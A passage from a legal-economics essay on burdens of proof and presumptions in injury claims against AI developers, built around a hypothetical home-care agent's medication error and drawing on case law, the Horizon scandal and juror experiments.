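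*Cost.* Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, show that relative cost is only half of the comparison. In their model, both sides know what the evidence shows, and the party with the burden presents it only if it helps. The court should therefore multiply each side's cost by the chance that it would have to present the evidence. The claimant should bear the burden if:

*probability of fault × claimant's cost < probability of no fault × defendant's cost*

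Suppose there is a 40 percent chance of a defect, and that it would cost the patient $50,000 to prove a defect and the developer $10,000 to prove there was none. The expected cost is $20,000 if the patient has the burden and $6,000 if the developer does, so the developer should have it. At that probability, the patient should have the burden only if the patient's cost is less than 1.5 times the developer's.

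One objection is that a court order for documents can give both sides the same evidence. Hay and Spier reply that the cost of searching those documents counts too. A patient who does not know which files matter may have to go through all of them, while the developer may already know.

But the paper's formula often favours defendants. In one of its examples, people comply with the law 90 percent of the time and the claimant's costs are 50 percent higher than the defendant's. Under the formula, the claimant should still bear the burden unless the facts already before the court are at least six times as likely after a breach as after compliance. A presumption whose basic facts are only weak evidence of a breach would fail that test.

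Hay and Spier also use "burden of proof" to mean the burden of production. Their argument about cost therefore supports a bursting-bubble presumption at least as well as a burden-shifting one.

A bursting-bubble presumption already penalizes silence, because a developer that produces no evidence loses. Concern about silence justifies shifting the burden of persuasion only if developers will produce or keep only the minimum unless they also bear the risk of an undecided jury.

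The burden of proof has only a limited effect on whether a developer produces evidence that already exists. Whichever side bears the burden, a developer will produce a helpful log and would rather hide a damaging one, though hiding it is less likely to work if an undecided jury must find for the patient. The burden could have a larger effect on which records a developer creates before anyone is hurt.

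### Will a heavier burden produce better records?

Parisi, Pi and Guerra (2022) examine this question in *Access to Evidence in Private International Law* with a hypothetical about dashboard cameras. A camera costs $1,000 and an accident causes a $10,000 loss. The driver is equally likely to have been careful or careless, and the other side can demand the recording.

If the law presumes the driver negligent, a camera cuts a careful driver's chance of liability from 50 to 20 percent, which is worth $3,000. It raises a careless driver's chance from 70 to 90 percent, which costs $2,000. After including the price of the camera, Parisi and colleagues conclude that the driver would be indifferent.

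Their calculation leaves out the 50 percent chance of each situation. Including it halves the gain to $1,500 and the legal risk to $1,000. After the $1,000 cost of the camera, the driver is $500 worse off under the presumption and would not install one. The same correction leaves the driver $2,500 worse off under the ordinary rule, where the claimant must prove negligence, so the presumption makes recording more attractive but still not worthwhile.

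The result could be different for AI agents because text logs are cheap. If recording cost $100 instead of $1,000, the driver would gain $400 by recording under the presumption of negligence and lose $1,600 by recording under the ordinary rule, so the burden of proof would determine whether the record existed.

The risk that a log will help the other side may discourage people from keeping one. Guerra and Parisi (2022), in *Investing in Private Evidence*, cite a study by Miller and Tucker suggesting that hospitals reduced their use of electronic records in US states that adopted rules on electronic discovery. Guerra and Parisi propose making such evidence harder for opponents to obtain, so that more people collect it. That might work for dashcams, but it would be a poor rule for the home-care case, because the patient cannot record what the agent does, and the company could keep logs for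 its own defence and withhold them whenever they helped the patient.

Liability can also discourage developers from looking for problems. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of lawsuits to make the leading AI companies less willing to investigate and disclose poorly understood risks. A burden-shifting presumption would partly offset this, because a developer that had not investigated would have less evidence to rebut the presumption. But a developer might still avoid a test that could reveal a defect in every copy of its model.

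Nobody has shown that burden-shifting would raise the completeness of AI records from 60 to 73 percent. The closest evidence is that drivers often use dashcams in European countries that presume negligence in traffic accidents. But Guerra and Parisi also report that every Italian insurer offers a discount for dashcams, and that European courts rarely force drivers to hand over recordings. The presumption may have contributed to dashcam use, but its effect is hard to separate from these other incentives.

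### Effects on care

Hay and Spier found that who bears the burden of proof does not affect how carefully a defendant behaves if the evidence is perfect, presenting it is cheap and the legal standard of care is efficient. Under those conditions, a court will hold a defendant liable if and only if the defendant was careless, whichever side has to present the evidence.

In *Do presumptions of negligence incentivize optimal precautions?*, Guerra, Luppi and Parisi (2022) drop the assumption of perfect evidence. Under their presumption of negligence, the defendant loses unless it proves it took care, so their model is closer to burden-shifting than to a bursting bubble.

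In a hypothetical negligence claim, a safety check costs a developer $3,000 per customer per year and reduces the chance of a $100,000 injury from 5 percent to 1 percent. The check is worth doing because it prevents $4,000 in expected harm.

- If injured people can always prove that the developer skipped the check, skipping it costs the developer $5,000 in expected damages. The developer does the check.
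- If they fail to prove it half the time, skipping the check costs only $2,500. The developer skips it.
- If the law presumes negligence, skipping the check again costs $5,000. Suppose a developer that did the check fails to prove it half the time, and that presenting its evidence costs $5,000. Its total expected cost is $3,550, so it does the check.

As proof becomes harder, the ordinary negligence rule becomes more like no liability, while presumed negligence becomes more like strict liability. This is a strong argument for shifting the burden of proof where records are often missing. But Guerra and colleagues warn that the effect could reverse if defendants can easily produce false evidence of care. A developer that could reliably win by presenting flattering but irrelevant tests would have little reason to do the safety check.

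Other people's care matters too, since the home-care company may be less careful if it expects the developer to pay. Guerra and colleagues describe an Italian rule that deals with a similar problem in motor vehicle collisions. The law presumes that both drivers contributed equally. A driver who proves reasonable care escapes liability, and if neither driver can prove this, they share the loss. The split rule for the home-care case would have a similar effect.

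Whether the injured person takes precautions is a smaller concern in the home-care case, because the patient could do little to prevent the error. It would matter more if the injured person had been giving the agent instructions. That person might be less careful if the developer had to prove them careless and had no record of the instructions.

Economists disagree about whether the defendant should bear the burden. Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, finds that when a dispute concerns how one party behaved, placing the burden on the other party has the greatest effect on behaviour. The patient would then have to prove that the developer was careless. Deffains and Fluet (2012), who study how concern for reputation encourages care, find that claimants should bear the burden when lawsuits are rare and defendants should bear it when lawsuits are frequent. Lawsuits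 over home-care agents are probably still rare, so this result also favours developers for now.

In these models, the best rule depends on how often proof fails, who can keep records, and how many people sue. Guerra and colleagues acknowledge that the actual effect on care is an empirical question.

### Settlements, weak claims and useful products

A presumption can also encourage meritless claims. Hay and Spier explain that a defendant with the burden of proof will pay something to avoid the cost of proving its case, so a claimant may sue even when the defendant did nothing wrong.

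Suppose re-running the model and preparing an expert report would cost the developer $30,000. Under a bursting-bubble presumption, the developer might pay up to that amount to settle a groundless claim. Now suppose the claim is for $600,000 and there is a 20 percent chance the jury will be undecided even after hearing the report. Under a burden-shifting presumption, the developer faces another $120,000 in expected damages and might pay up to $150,000 to settle.

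Setting demanding basic facts for the presumption is the best protection against groundless claims, because they have much less settlement value if the patient must first have a doctor testify that the agent's change could cause the injury. But shifting the burden of proof will not necessarily increase the total number of lawsuits. Guerra and colleagues cite work by Demougin and Fluet showing that a small change in favour of defendants can lead to more litigation.

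Kaplow is mainly concerned with a different problem, which is that people give up useful activities because they fear being held liable by mistake. For example, doctors may avoid high-risk patients. A developer might refuse to let customers use its model for medication, even if that use would prevent more injuries than it caused.

Kaplow argues that the law should require strong evidence where liability would discourage a lot of useful activity and prevent little harm. It should accept weaker evidence where the harm is severe and easy to deter, and where liability would discourage little useful activity. This suggests that legislators should vary the presumption's effect by type of AI system. A burden-shifting presumption is easier to defend for an agent that can change a dose without approval than for one that only suggests delivery times. Kaplow admits that the data needed to calculate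 the best threshold is not readily available.

### A bursting-bubble presumption that is hard to burst

A legislature might get much of the benefit of shifting the burden of persuasion by making a "bursting bubble" presumption harder to rebut. It could provide that the presumption ends only when the developer produces the model version, inputs and settings involved and lets an independent expert re-run them. An engineer's tests on a later version would not be enough.

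This rule treats missing evidence and inconclusive evidence differently. A developer that failed to keep the required records would lose on the presumed fact, but one that produced everything would not lose just because nobody could explain the model's decision.

Suppose that in 250 of the 400 undecidable incidents, the developer could have kept the decisive records but did not. The system was at fault in 100 of these and the human in 150. In the other 150 incidents, the developer has every required record but the evidence is inconclusive, and the system was at fault in 60 of them. Under the demanding test, 150 awards would be wrong and 60 valid claims would fail. That makes 210 errors, fewer than under burden-shifting (240) but more than under an ordinary bursting-bubble rule (160).

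If developers responded by keeping all the decisive records, the demanding test would leave only the 60 failed claims, while burden-shifting with the same records would still produce 90 wrong awards. The demanding test would do better in this example, but burden-shifting would do better if the system were at fault in most of the inconclusive cases.

The weakness of requiring specific records by law is that legislators have to know in advance which ones will matter. Parisi and colleagues similarly object to laws that require particular recording technologies, because the best choice varies between uses, older equipment may be expensive to adapt, and new technology can make the requirement outdated. Under a burden-shifting rule, developers would decide which records to keep.

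A statute could reduce this problem by specifying what the records must let an expert do, such as reproduce the agent's decision using the information it had at the time. It would also need an exception for records that only the deployer could have kept.

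## What judges do with presumptions

Judges may have to rule on a presumption's effect at four points in a case. The table shows what they do at each point if the developer has offered a plausible but doubtful explanation, such as the engineer's tests on a slightly later version of the home-care agent.

| Stage | Bursting-bubble presumption | Burden-shifting presumption |
|---|---|---|
| Summary judgment (before trial, on written evidence) | The developer wins unless the patient's other evidence could support a finding of defect | The case goes to trial |
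| Close of the evidence | The judge applies the same test to the trial testimony | The jury decides |
| Jury instructions | The judge gives the patient the burden of persuasion and should not mention the presumption | The judge gives the developer the burden of persuasion |
| Appeal | Did the trial judge let the presumption survive the rebuttal? | Did the basic facts justify shifting the burden to this defendant? |

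### The employer's explanation in *Burdine*

American judges have long applied a bursting-bubble presumption in employment discrimination cases. Under a 1973 Supreme Court decision, *McDonnell Douglas v. Green*, a rejected job applicant could trigger the presumption by proving four basic facts: the applicant belonged to a racial minority, was qualified for a job the employer was trying to fill, and did not get it, and the employer kept looking for people with the same qualifications. Courts adapt the list to other kinds of discrimination.

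These facts rule out the most common innocent reasons for a rejection, such as a lack of qualifications. The basic facts in the home-care presumption rule out much less, because even if the agent made the medication change, the cause could be an outdated list or a wrong setting. Those are probably the most common explanations in which the developer is not at fault.

In *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), the US Supreme Court decided what an employer must do to rebut the presumption. Burdine worked for a Texas state agency and applied to direct its job-training programme. The agency left the post open for six months and then gave it to a man from another division. It also dismissed Burdine and two colleagues, though it soon rehired her elsewhere in the agency. The agency's director testified that the three did not work well together.

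An appeals court ruled that the agency had to prove that it had lawful reasons and that the people it hired or kept were better qualified. The court feared that employers could otherwise invent a respectable reason. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that an employer loses if it stays silent, but that to respond it only has to produce admissible evidence of a lawful reason, without proving that this was the real reason.

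The Court gave three grounds for thinking that workers could cope with this rule:

- The employer's explanation must be clear and reasonably specific, so the worker knows what to attack.
- The employer will usually try to prove its explanation anyway, because it wants to convince the factfinder.
- The worker can demand documents and can use the files of the federal agency that investigates discrimination complaints.

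The first point would be valuable in an AI case, because an engineer could not burst the presumption just by testifying that the model worked as designed. The second applies to developers too. The third is much weaker, because the home-care patient has no investigator's file and part of the log is missing.

### When nobody believes the explanation

In *St. Mary's Honor Center et al. v. Hicks* (1993), the US Supreme Court considered whether a worker automatically wins if the factfinder rejects the employer's reasons. Melvin Hicks, a Black shift commander at a Missouri halfway house, had a satisfactory record until new managers took over in January 1984. By June they had suspended, reprimanded, demoted and dismissed him.

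The employer offered two lawful reasons, and the trial judge, who sat without a jury, believed neither. Hicks's colleagues had committed similar or worse violations and received lighter punishment or none. The judge also found that Hicks's supervisor had provoked the final argument to get Hicks to threaten him. Hicks still lost because, in the judge's view, he had proved a "crusade to terminate him" but not that the motive was racial rather than personal.

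An appeals court disagreed and held that Hicks was entitled to win. The Supreme Court reversed, five to four. Justice Scalia wrote for the Court that the employer had rebutted the presumption by producing its reasons, whether or not they were true, because the stage of producing reasons "can involve no credibility assessment". Disproving the reasons often helps a worker considerably, and the factfinder may then find discrimination but is not required to.

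The remaining inference can still get a worker past summary judgment. In *Combs v. Plantation Patterns*, the Eleventh Circuit defended its rule that a worker who has triggered the presumption can take the case to the factfinder with evidence that could discredit all of the employer's reasons. The Supreme Court took a broadly similar view in *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000), but allowed judges to end cases where the evidence of discrimination is still too weak.

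Hicks's lawyers argued that an employer with a "phony reason" should not be better off than one that says nothing. Scalia replied that procedure often works this way: a defendant who files a false denial gets to contest a lawsuit that he would have lost by default if he had ignored it. He also pointed out that the law has other penalties for perjury. Scalia's reply explains why the result in *Hicks* is consistent with a bursting-bubble presumption, but it gives a legislature little reason to choose that kind of presumption in a new statute.

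### A doubtful explanation from a developer

A developer in the home-care case could benefit from *Hicks* in the same way. If its engineer blames an outdated medication list and the patient proves that the list was current, the jurors will reject the engineer's explanation. But the patient does not automatically win, because the company might have set a wrong limit, just as Hicks's supervisor might have disliked him personally.

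The dissenting justices in *Hicks* worried that workers would have to disprove every innocent reason a factfinder might find in the record, including reasons the employer never gave. The majority answered that the employer's reasons are part of the record, because the employer sets them out through the evidence it introduces. The dissenters' worry is more serious when three parties share control, because each additional party gives the jury more explanations to consider.

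A discredited explanation also proves less against a developer than against an employer. An employer usually knows why it dismissed someone, so a false reason suggests that it is hiding the true one. A developer may not know why its model acted as it did, so an engineer's wrong guess is only weak evidence of a defect.

The developer's explanation, however, is easier to test than the employer's explanation for dismissing Hicks, because an expert may be able to re-run the agent. A legislature that chooses a bursting-bubble presumption should therefore adopt *Burdine*'s requirement of a specific explanation and require the developer to supply whatever an expert needs to test it.

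### Presume, infer, or neither

The committee that drafted the federal rule on presumptions believed that jury instructions would "present no particular difficulties" under its burden-shifting draft, but Congress enacted a different rule that made instructing juries harder.

Under the conference report on that rule, reprinted in the U.S. Code, if the developer offers no contrary evidence, the judge tells jurors that they may *presume* a defect. If the developer does offer contrary evidence, the judge may tell them only that they may *infer* one. This second instruction is optional, so two judges who hear the same evidence could properly instruct their juries differently.

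Lawyers understand the difference, but jurors who hear "you may presume a defect" could easily take it as permission to guess.

Some judges and lawyers avoided the federal rule for similar reasons. Broadfoot's *Presumptions Under Arizona Law* reports that the drafters of Arizona's evidence rules declined to adopt it in 1977 because they were unsure of its procedural effect. Lawyers there were still trying to work out the answer from case law in 1993. The paper also quotes Edmund Morgan's complaint that the role of presumptions in real lawsuits was "almost negligible" compared with the confusion they caused. Morgan was giving his impression, not a count of cases, and was campaigning for a simpler rule at the time.

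Idaho has a clearer solution. Under the Idaho Supreme Court's *Idaho Rules of Evidence Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally* (2018), the judge must not instruct the jury on the presumption if the opponent produces enough evidence. Otherwise, the judge must tell the jury that the presumed fact "has been proved", without using the word "presumption".

This means the judge doesn't have to explain the difference between presuming and inferring, and it makes clear that an unanswered presumption is mandatory. It leaves two smaller problems. First, the judge can hardly tell jurors that a defect has been proved if they still have to decide whether the agent made the change. The instruction would have to say that the defect is proved if they find that the agent made the change. Second, the rule does not specify whether the judge may mention the ordinary inference from the agent's action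 after the presumption is rebutted. Minnesota's drafting committee would allow that if the underlying facts are strong enough.

### A presumption that did not survive the appeal

*Anesthesiology Care Consultants v. Kretzer* (Florida District Court of Appeal, 2001) shows how much a claimant can lose when a trial judge applies a presumption too readily. Amanda Kretzer, a child, allegedly developed a jaw-joint disorder after sinus surgery. Her mother sued the medical practice whose staff gave the anaesthetic and the surgical centre whose staff monitored her recovery.

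Before trial, the judge ruled that the medical notes were inadequate and applied the *Valcin* presumption of negligence to both defendants. Kretzer's lawyers stressed the presumption in their opening and closing statements but called no expert to testify that the practice had fallen below accepted standards. After one day of trial, the centre settled for $250,000 and admitted partial responsibility. The jury found the centre 80 percent liable and the practice 20 percent.

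The appeals court reversed the judgment against the practice. The only inadequate notes concerned Amanda's recovery, which was the centre's responsibility, and the gaps in them did not prevent her mother from proving a case about the anaesthetic. With the presumption set aside, the court found no evidence that the practice had been negligent, so the presumption had almost certainly produced the 20 percent share.

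Kretzer asked for a new trial because her lawyers had relied on a ruling that had stood for two years. The court refused and ordered a verdict for the practice. It reasoned that she had known throughout the practice disputed the ruling, and had every reason to prepare other evidence.

The court was right about the presumption, and a judge in the home-care case should likewise rule separately on each defendant. But refusing a new trial seems harsh, because a patient with little money may reasonably decide not to pay for an expert after a judge has put the burden on the other side. A legislature could allow a new trial when an appeals court removes a presumption that the claimant had relied on, or let either side appeal the ruling on the presumption before trial.

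### The English presumption that computers work

The presumption in *Kretzer* was meant to help the person without the records, but a common-law presumption in England often helps the party that holds them. Criminal courts there assume that a computer worked properly until someone produces evidence that it did not, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains.

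Until its repeal took effect in 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. The common-law presumption has applied since then, as the Law Society of Ireland's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* and the New Law Journal's *Computer evidence under scrutiny* explain.

The best-known cases involve Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office. Horizon's faults created false shortfalls in the accounts of local branches run by subpostmasters, many of whom the Post Office prosecuted for theft or false accounting. The Ministry of Justice accepts that courts convicted hundreds of innocent people. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* puts the number of wrongful prosecutions at more than 900.

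As the ministry states it, this is a bursting-bubble presumption, so a subpostmaster needed only to produce some evidence that Horizon was unreliable. But the Post Office and Fujitsu held that evidence. Seema Misra's lawyers repeatedly sought more information about Horizon before her conviction in 2010. She went to prison while pregnant, and the Court of Appeal did not quash her conviction until 2021. Even this weaker kind of presumption can be very hard to rebut if the opponent cannot examine the system.

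People often describe the presumption as stronger than it is. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on algorithms in criminal justice, told the ministry that courts assume the computer is right unless the defendant can *prove* otherwise, which would be a burden-shifting presumption. More importantly, the project said that even a software expert may be unable to explain a "black box" system, let alone a lay defendant.

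The presumption's contribution to the Horizon convictions is also uncertain. The journalist who runs the Post Office Scandal site writes in *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* that, to his knowledge, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a subpostmaster's case, though others argue that it reversed the burden of proof in practice. The ministry has blamed failures to question and disclose the evidence. Both explanations could be right, since a court that assumes a computer works has less reason to order disclosure of its faults.

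In the home-care case, an English court might start by presuming that the company's three recorded times are accurate. A coordinator who remembers having only three seconds to respond would then need evidence that a clock was wrong, and the company has the clocks. The developer might even argue that the agent is a computer, so the court should presume it was working. A statute that presumes a defect should therefore expressly override the common-law presumption.

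### Slow reform in England

The ministry asked for evidence on reform in January 2025. More than a year later, a member of the House of Lords asked what had come of it and complained that it was taking too long (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

On March 10, 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to abolish the presumption. Courts could still have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. According to Parallel Parliament, she withdrew the amendment because the government planned to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, reluctantly accepted this but said it left an "absurdity" in place.

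Ministers' main objection to abolishing the presumption is that almost every criminal case involves computer evidence. Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* records Baroness Kidron quoting two former ministers from successive governments, who both warned of extra work or delay for prosecutors. The objection is a good argument against requiring proof in every case, but a weaker one against Chakrabarti's amendment, which would have required proof only after a reasonable challenge. Arbuthnot cited the government's comparison with France, Germany and India, which all have stricter requirements, and noted that their criminal courts still function.

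The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* record the same worry about "potentially severe consequences" if parties had to establish in every case that a computer worked. The committee approved a narrower set of changes to the hearsay rules, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. But the committee's *Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made on 29 June, left the hearsay rules unchanged.

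Procedural rules may not be able to abolish the presumption. At its 12 June 2026 meeting, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law, and the same limit may well apply to the presumption. New criminal rules also would not help in a civil claim like the home-care patient's. Arbuthnot asked the government to look at the civil rules too.

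According to Parallel Parliament, Kidron asked how a person harmed by a computer error could make their case without proper access to the system. That access matters more than the wording of the presumption. A party that wants a court to presume its system reliable should first have to give the other side the error reports and a fair chance to test the system.

### Two model instructions

The two jury instructions below are for the home-care patient's claim against the developer, after the engineer has testified. Both state what happens if the jurors cannot decide, without using the word "presumption".

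**Bursting-bubble rule**

> The patient must persuade you that it is more likely than not that a defect in the agent caused the injury. Consider all the evidence, including the log, the doctor's testimony and the engineer's testimony. If you cannot decide whether a defect caused the injury, you must find for the developer.

The judge should give this instruction only if the patient's evidence could support a finding of defect without the presumption. Otherwise, the judge should end the claim before it reaches the jury.

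**Burden-shifting rule**

> First decide whether the patient has persuaded you that the agent made the medication change and that a change of this kind can cause this kind of injury. If so, the developer must persuade you that, more likely than not, no defect in the agent caused the injury. If you cannot decide, you must find for the patient on this question. If the patient has not persuaded you of both facts, the patient must persuade you that a defect in the agent caused the injury. If you then cannot decide, you must find for the developer.

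## What juries do with presumptions and shared blame

There seems to be no published experiment on whether people actually reach different verdicts under a bursting-bubble instruction and a burden-shifting one.

Most experiments on the burden of proof vary the *standard* of proof, which is how sure jurors have to be, and keep the burden on the same party. They can show whether jurors respond to instructions about proof, but not what happens when the burden shifts to the other party.

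### Do jurors follow instructions on proof?

The closest experiment concerns the presumption of patent validity. To overcome that presumption, a challenger needs "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than "more likely than not" but lower than "beyond a reasonable doubt". In *Standards of Proof in Civil Litigation*, Schwartz and Seaman (2013) gave 500 American adults a short written account of a dispute over a golf-ball patent and one of three instructions.

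| Instruction on what the challenger must prove | Participants | Found the patent invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and convincing evidence | 166 | 27.1 percent |
| The same, plus a sentence saying the burden is easier to meet because the patent office never saw the key evidence | 172 | 43.6 percent |
| More probable than not | 162 | 38.3 percent |

The lower standard helped the challenger, as it is meant to. But the extra sentence in the second instruction helped at least as much, without changing the formal standard. In the home-care case, a judge's passing comment about the missing log could matter as much as the burden of proof. The effect of the standard may not be robust, because a pilot study with 150 new law students found no significant difference between the instructions.

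Schwartz and Seaman also describe two experiments by Kagehiro and Stanton (1985), in which 198 and 220 psychology students decided a civil case from a written summary. When the instructions expressed the standard as a percentage, plaintiffs won less often as the standard rose. With the usual legal wording, changing the standard had no significant effect on verdicts. A later review, *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, reports that plaintiffs also won less often under higher standards when the instructions combined the legal wording with a number.

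Stating the standard of proof as a number doesn't solve every problem, however. McKinlay (2017), in *Adding a numerical description to civil standard of proof jury instructions*, tested 67 law students with statistical evidence that put the chance of liability at 70, 51 or 50.01 percent. They still had trouble assigning liability correctly when the instruction gave the standard as 51 percent.

The legal wording fails partly because many jurors misunderstand it. Slides from Northeastern University (2023) describe a study in which more than half of former jurors thought "a preponderance of the evidence", the traditional phrase for "more likely than not", meant either pondering the evidence slowly or looking at exhibits in the jury room. In a survey of 68 Wyoming civil jurors, 38 percent wrongly believed the plaintiff had to prove the claim beyond a reasonable doubt.

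Jurors may also demand more certainty than the law does. In the early 1970s, Simon and Mahan asked judges and people called for jury service in Illinois to express the civil standard of proof as a percentage. The median judge said 54 percent and the median juror 75 percent. Berg later found a threshold of about 80 percent in *Quantification of standards of proof thresholds in criminal and civil litigation*.

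If jurors applied a 75 percent threshold to whichever party had the burden, the choice of presumption would matter far more than Kaplow's range of 45 to 55 percent suggests. The home-care patient would have to show a 75 percent chance of a defect under the bursting-bubble rule. Under the burden-shifting rule, the developer would have to show a 75 percent chance that there was no defect, so the patient would win if the chance of a defect was above 25 percent. The two rules would lead to different verdicts whenever that chance was between 25 and 75 percent.

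Schwartz and Seaman's results suggest that the real range is narrower when an instruction uses plain words. Schwartz and Seaman asked participants how likely it was that the patent was invalid, and only 25 of the 500 gave an answer that clearly clashed with their verdict. An answer clashed if, for example, someone told to apply "more probable than not" thought invalidity was at least 60 percent likely but still upheld the patent. However, participants gave their verdict first, so some may have chosen a percentage to match it.

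### Dividing blame between a human and a machine

In 2020, Awad and colleagues asked people about fatal crashes in cars with two drivers who shared control. If only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. If both drivers made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than they would have blamed a human in its place. A jury that reacted this way in the home-care case might assign too little blame to the developer if the agent made a bad change and the coordinator carelessly approved it.

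That result does not hold everywhere. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Franklin and colleagues in which automated drivers received more blame than human ones in every situation tested.

Nguyen and colleagues ran an experiment that is closer to a real verdict, since a court cannot order an AI system to pay. They asked 199 Americans to divide the fault in two of four invented accidents, including one in which an AI system deleted a business's data. At first, participants could assign fault to the victim, the company behind the system, the person using it and the system itself. About 36 percent blamed the system in at least one accident. One participant gave it 65 percent of the fault for deleting the data and gave the company none, reasoning that the company was not directly involved.

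The researchers then told participants that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the blame again. The table shows how three participants who had started with identical percentages divided the blame the second time.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Second answer, participant A | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
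| Second answer, participant B | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Second answer, participant C | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

Participant A moved all the system's blame to the company, and Participant B spread it roughly in proportion. Participant C moved it to the victim and the user, and also cut the company's share. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the system, the share of the victim, the user or both rose noticeably. In 26 of 95, it rose more than a proportional split would explain.

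For the home-care patient, this means jurors could blame the coordinator for what the agent did. A judge could try to prevent this by telling them which company is legally responsible for the agent's actions, though nobody seems to have tested whether that works.

In the last part of the experiment, participants learned how their fault percentages would affect the money each party paid. Some saw a rule with a threshold, such as one that denies a victim any compensation once the victim's fault reaches 50 percent. These participants rarely moved a party across the threshold, and those who did gave reasons unrelated to the rule. Jurors may therefore be poor judges of what influenced them, so researchers should compare verdicts instead of asking jurors whether an instruction mattered.

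### Warnings, overrides and time

In an experiment described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 people considered lawsuits against radiologists who had missed an abnormality, and judged them more harshly if an AI system had found it. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, the difference shrank when participants learned the system's error rates. A coordinator accused of ignoring the agent's warnings should therefore be able to show how many of them were false alarms.

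Whether a radiologist reads a scan before seeing the AI's result also affects blame. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who overruled an AI system that had correctly flagged a brain bleed. The patient then received a blood thinner and suffered permanent brain damage. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7 percent of participants sided with the patient. When the radiologist had also read it beforehand without the AI, 52.9 percent did, although the mistake and the injury were the same. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, told AJMC (2026) that the second reading takes more time but should reduce liability.

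The home-care coordinator followed the AI system instead of overruling it. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, studied both choices with a case about a cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a seven-point scale. These are the average ratings from 1,202 US adults:

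| The AI system recommended | Doctor accepted | Doctor rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The standard dose | 5.45 | 4.74 |
| A nonstandard dose | 5.16 | 5.03 |

Rejecting standard advice seemed least reasonable, while accepting and rejecting unusual advice seemed about equally reasonable. Tacconelli and colleagues found the same two results among 248 German doctors and 1,358 other German adults. These results matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts and do not use lay juries.

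These results suggest that most jurors would find it reasonable to approve a change that looked routine. But the differences were under one point, and participants were not asked to divide blame between the doctor and the company that made the system.

The right to override also seems to increase blame. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites a study by Zhai and colleagues in which people held humans less responsible as cars became more automated, partly because they seemed to have less control. But other researchers found that participants still assigned some blame to people in fully automated cars, who had no direct control, partly because participants expected them to foresee the harm.

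Who carries out the final act also matters. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), either a human told an AI system to make money or the AI system told the human, and the one receiving the instruction chose to do it by hacking banks. Participants put more blame on whichever did the hacking. By analogy, jurors might blame the home-care agent more if the change took effect at 14:02:10, and the coordinator more if it took effect only on approval.

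None of these experiments varied how long the human had to respond, so they don't show whether jurors would treat an eight-second approval differently from a one-minute approval. All of them also used short written cases, usually with no discussion among participants.

### Firefighters' cancers and vaccine injuries

Governments also use presumptions in compensation schemes, where officials and insurers decide claims without juries. Many US states, for example, presume that firefighters' work caused certain cancers they develop. The available figures on these schemes don't make it easy to test whether presumptions help claimants.

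In Maine, employers challenged the claims of 33 firefighters between January 2013 and March 2023, Bangor Daily News (2023) reports. Eighteen won payment, nine gave up and six were still waiting. Two-thirds of the finished disputes ended in payment, but the figures cover only challenged claims and include no comparable workers without a presumption. In Texas, workers had disputed only about 30 denials of cancer claims, according to Insurance Journal (2018), and a presumption does not help someone who gives up after the first refusal.

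Disputes can also shift to the basic facts. FireRescue1 reports that some firefighters lost their claims because they could not prove enough exposure to carcinogens, and it advises firefighters to log their exposures. The home-care patient could face the same problem if the surviving log did not show that the agent made the change.

In California, it is hard to compare workers who file cancer claims with a presumption to those who file without one. RAND's *Industrial Cancers in California's Workers' Compensation System* finds that the great majority of cancer claimants are public safety workers who have a presumption, and that they differ substantially from the others. Small numbers are another obstacle. The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries (2021) reports that the state's firefighters filed only 330 claims covered by its presumption law from 2000 to 2017, and that 35 percent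 of those were for cancer.

Even an accurate acceptance rate could be misleading, because a presumption changes who applies. Suppose that without a presumption, 100 firefighters with strong claims apply and 60 succeed. With the presumption, 80 of those 100 succeed, but another 100 firefighters with weaker claims also apply and 30 of them succeed. The acceptance rate falls from 60 to 55 percent, although the presumption has helped both groups.

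The US vaccine injury programme comes closer to a natural comparison because it handles claims with and without a presumption. Congress created it in 1986, and officials called special masters decide the claims (Congressional Research Service, *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters*, 2026). An official table lists injuries for each vaccine. If a listed injury appears within the specified time, the special master presumes the vaccine caused it unless there is proof of another cause. Claimants with other injuries must prove causation with medical records and expert testimony, according to American Action Forum's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program*.

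Comparing success rates for the two groups would still not isolate the effect of the presumption. The government has reason to list the injuries with the best evidence of a link to vaccines, so listed claims should succeed more often even without a presumption. GAO's *Vaccine Injury Compensation* (2014) also found that many of the more than 9,800 claims filed since fiscal year 1999 ended in negotiated settlements, which do not show whether a special master would have accepted causation. Most claims took several years, so a presumption does not guarantee a quick decision.

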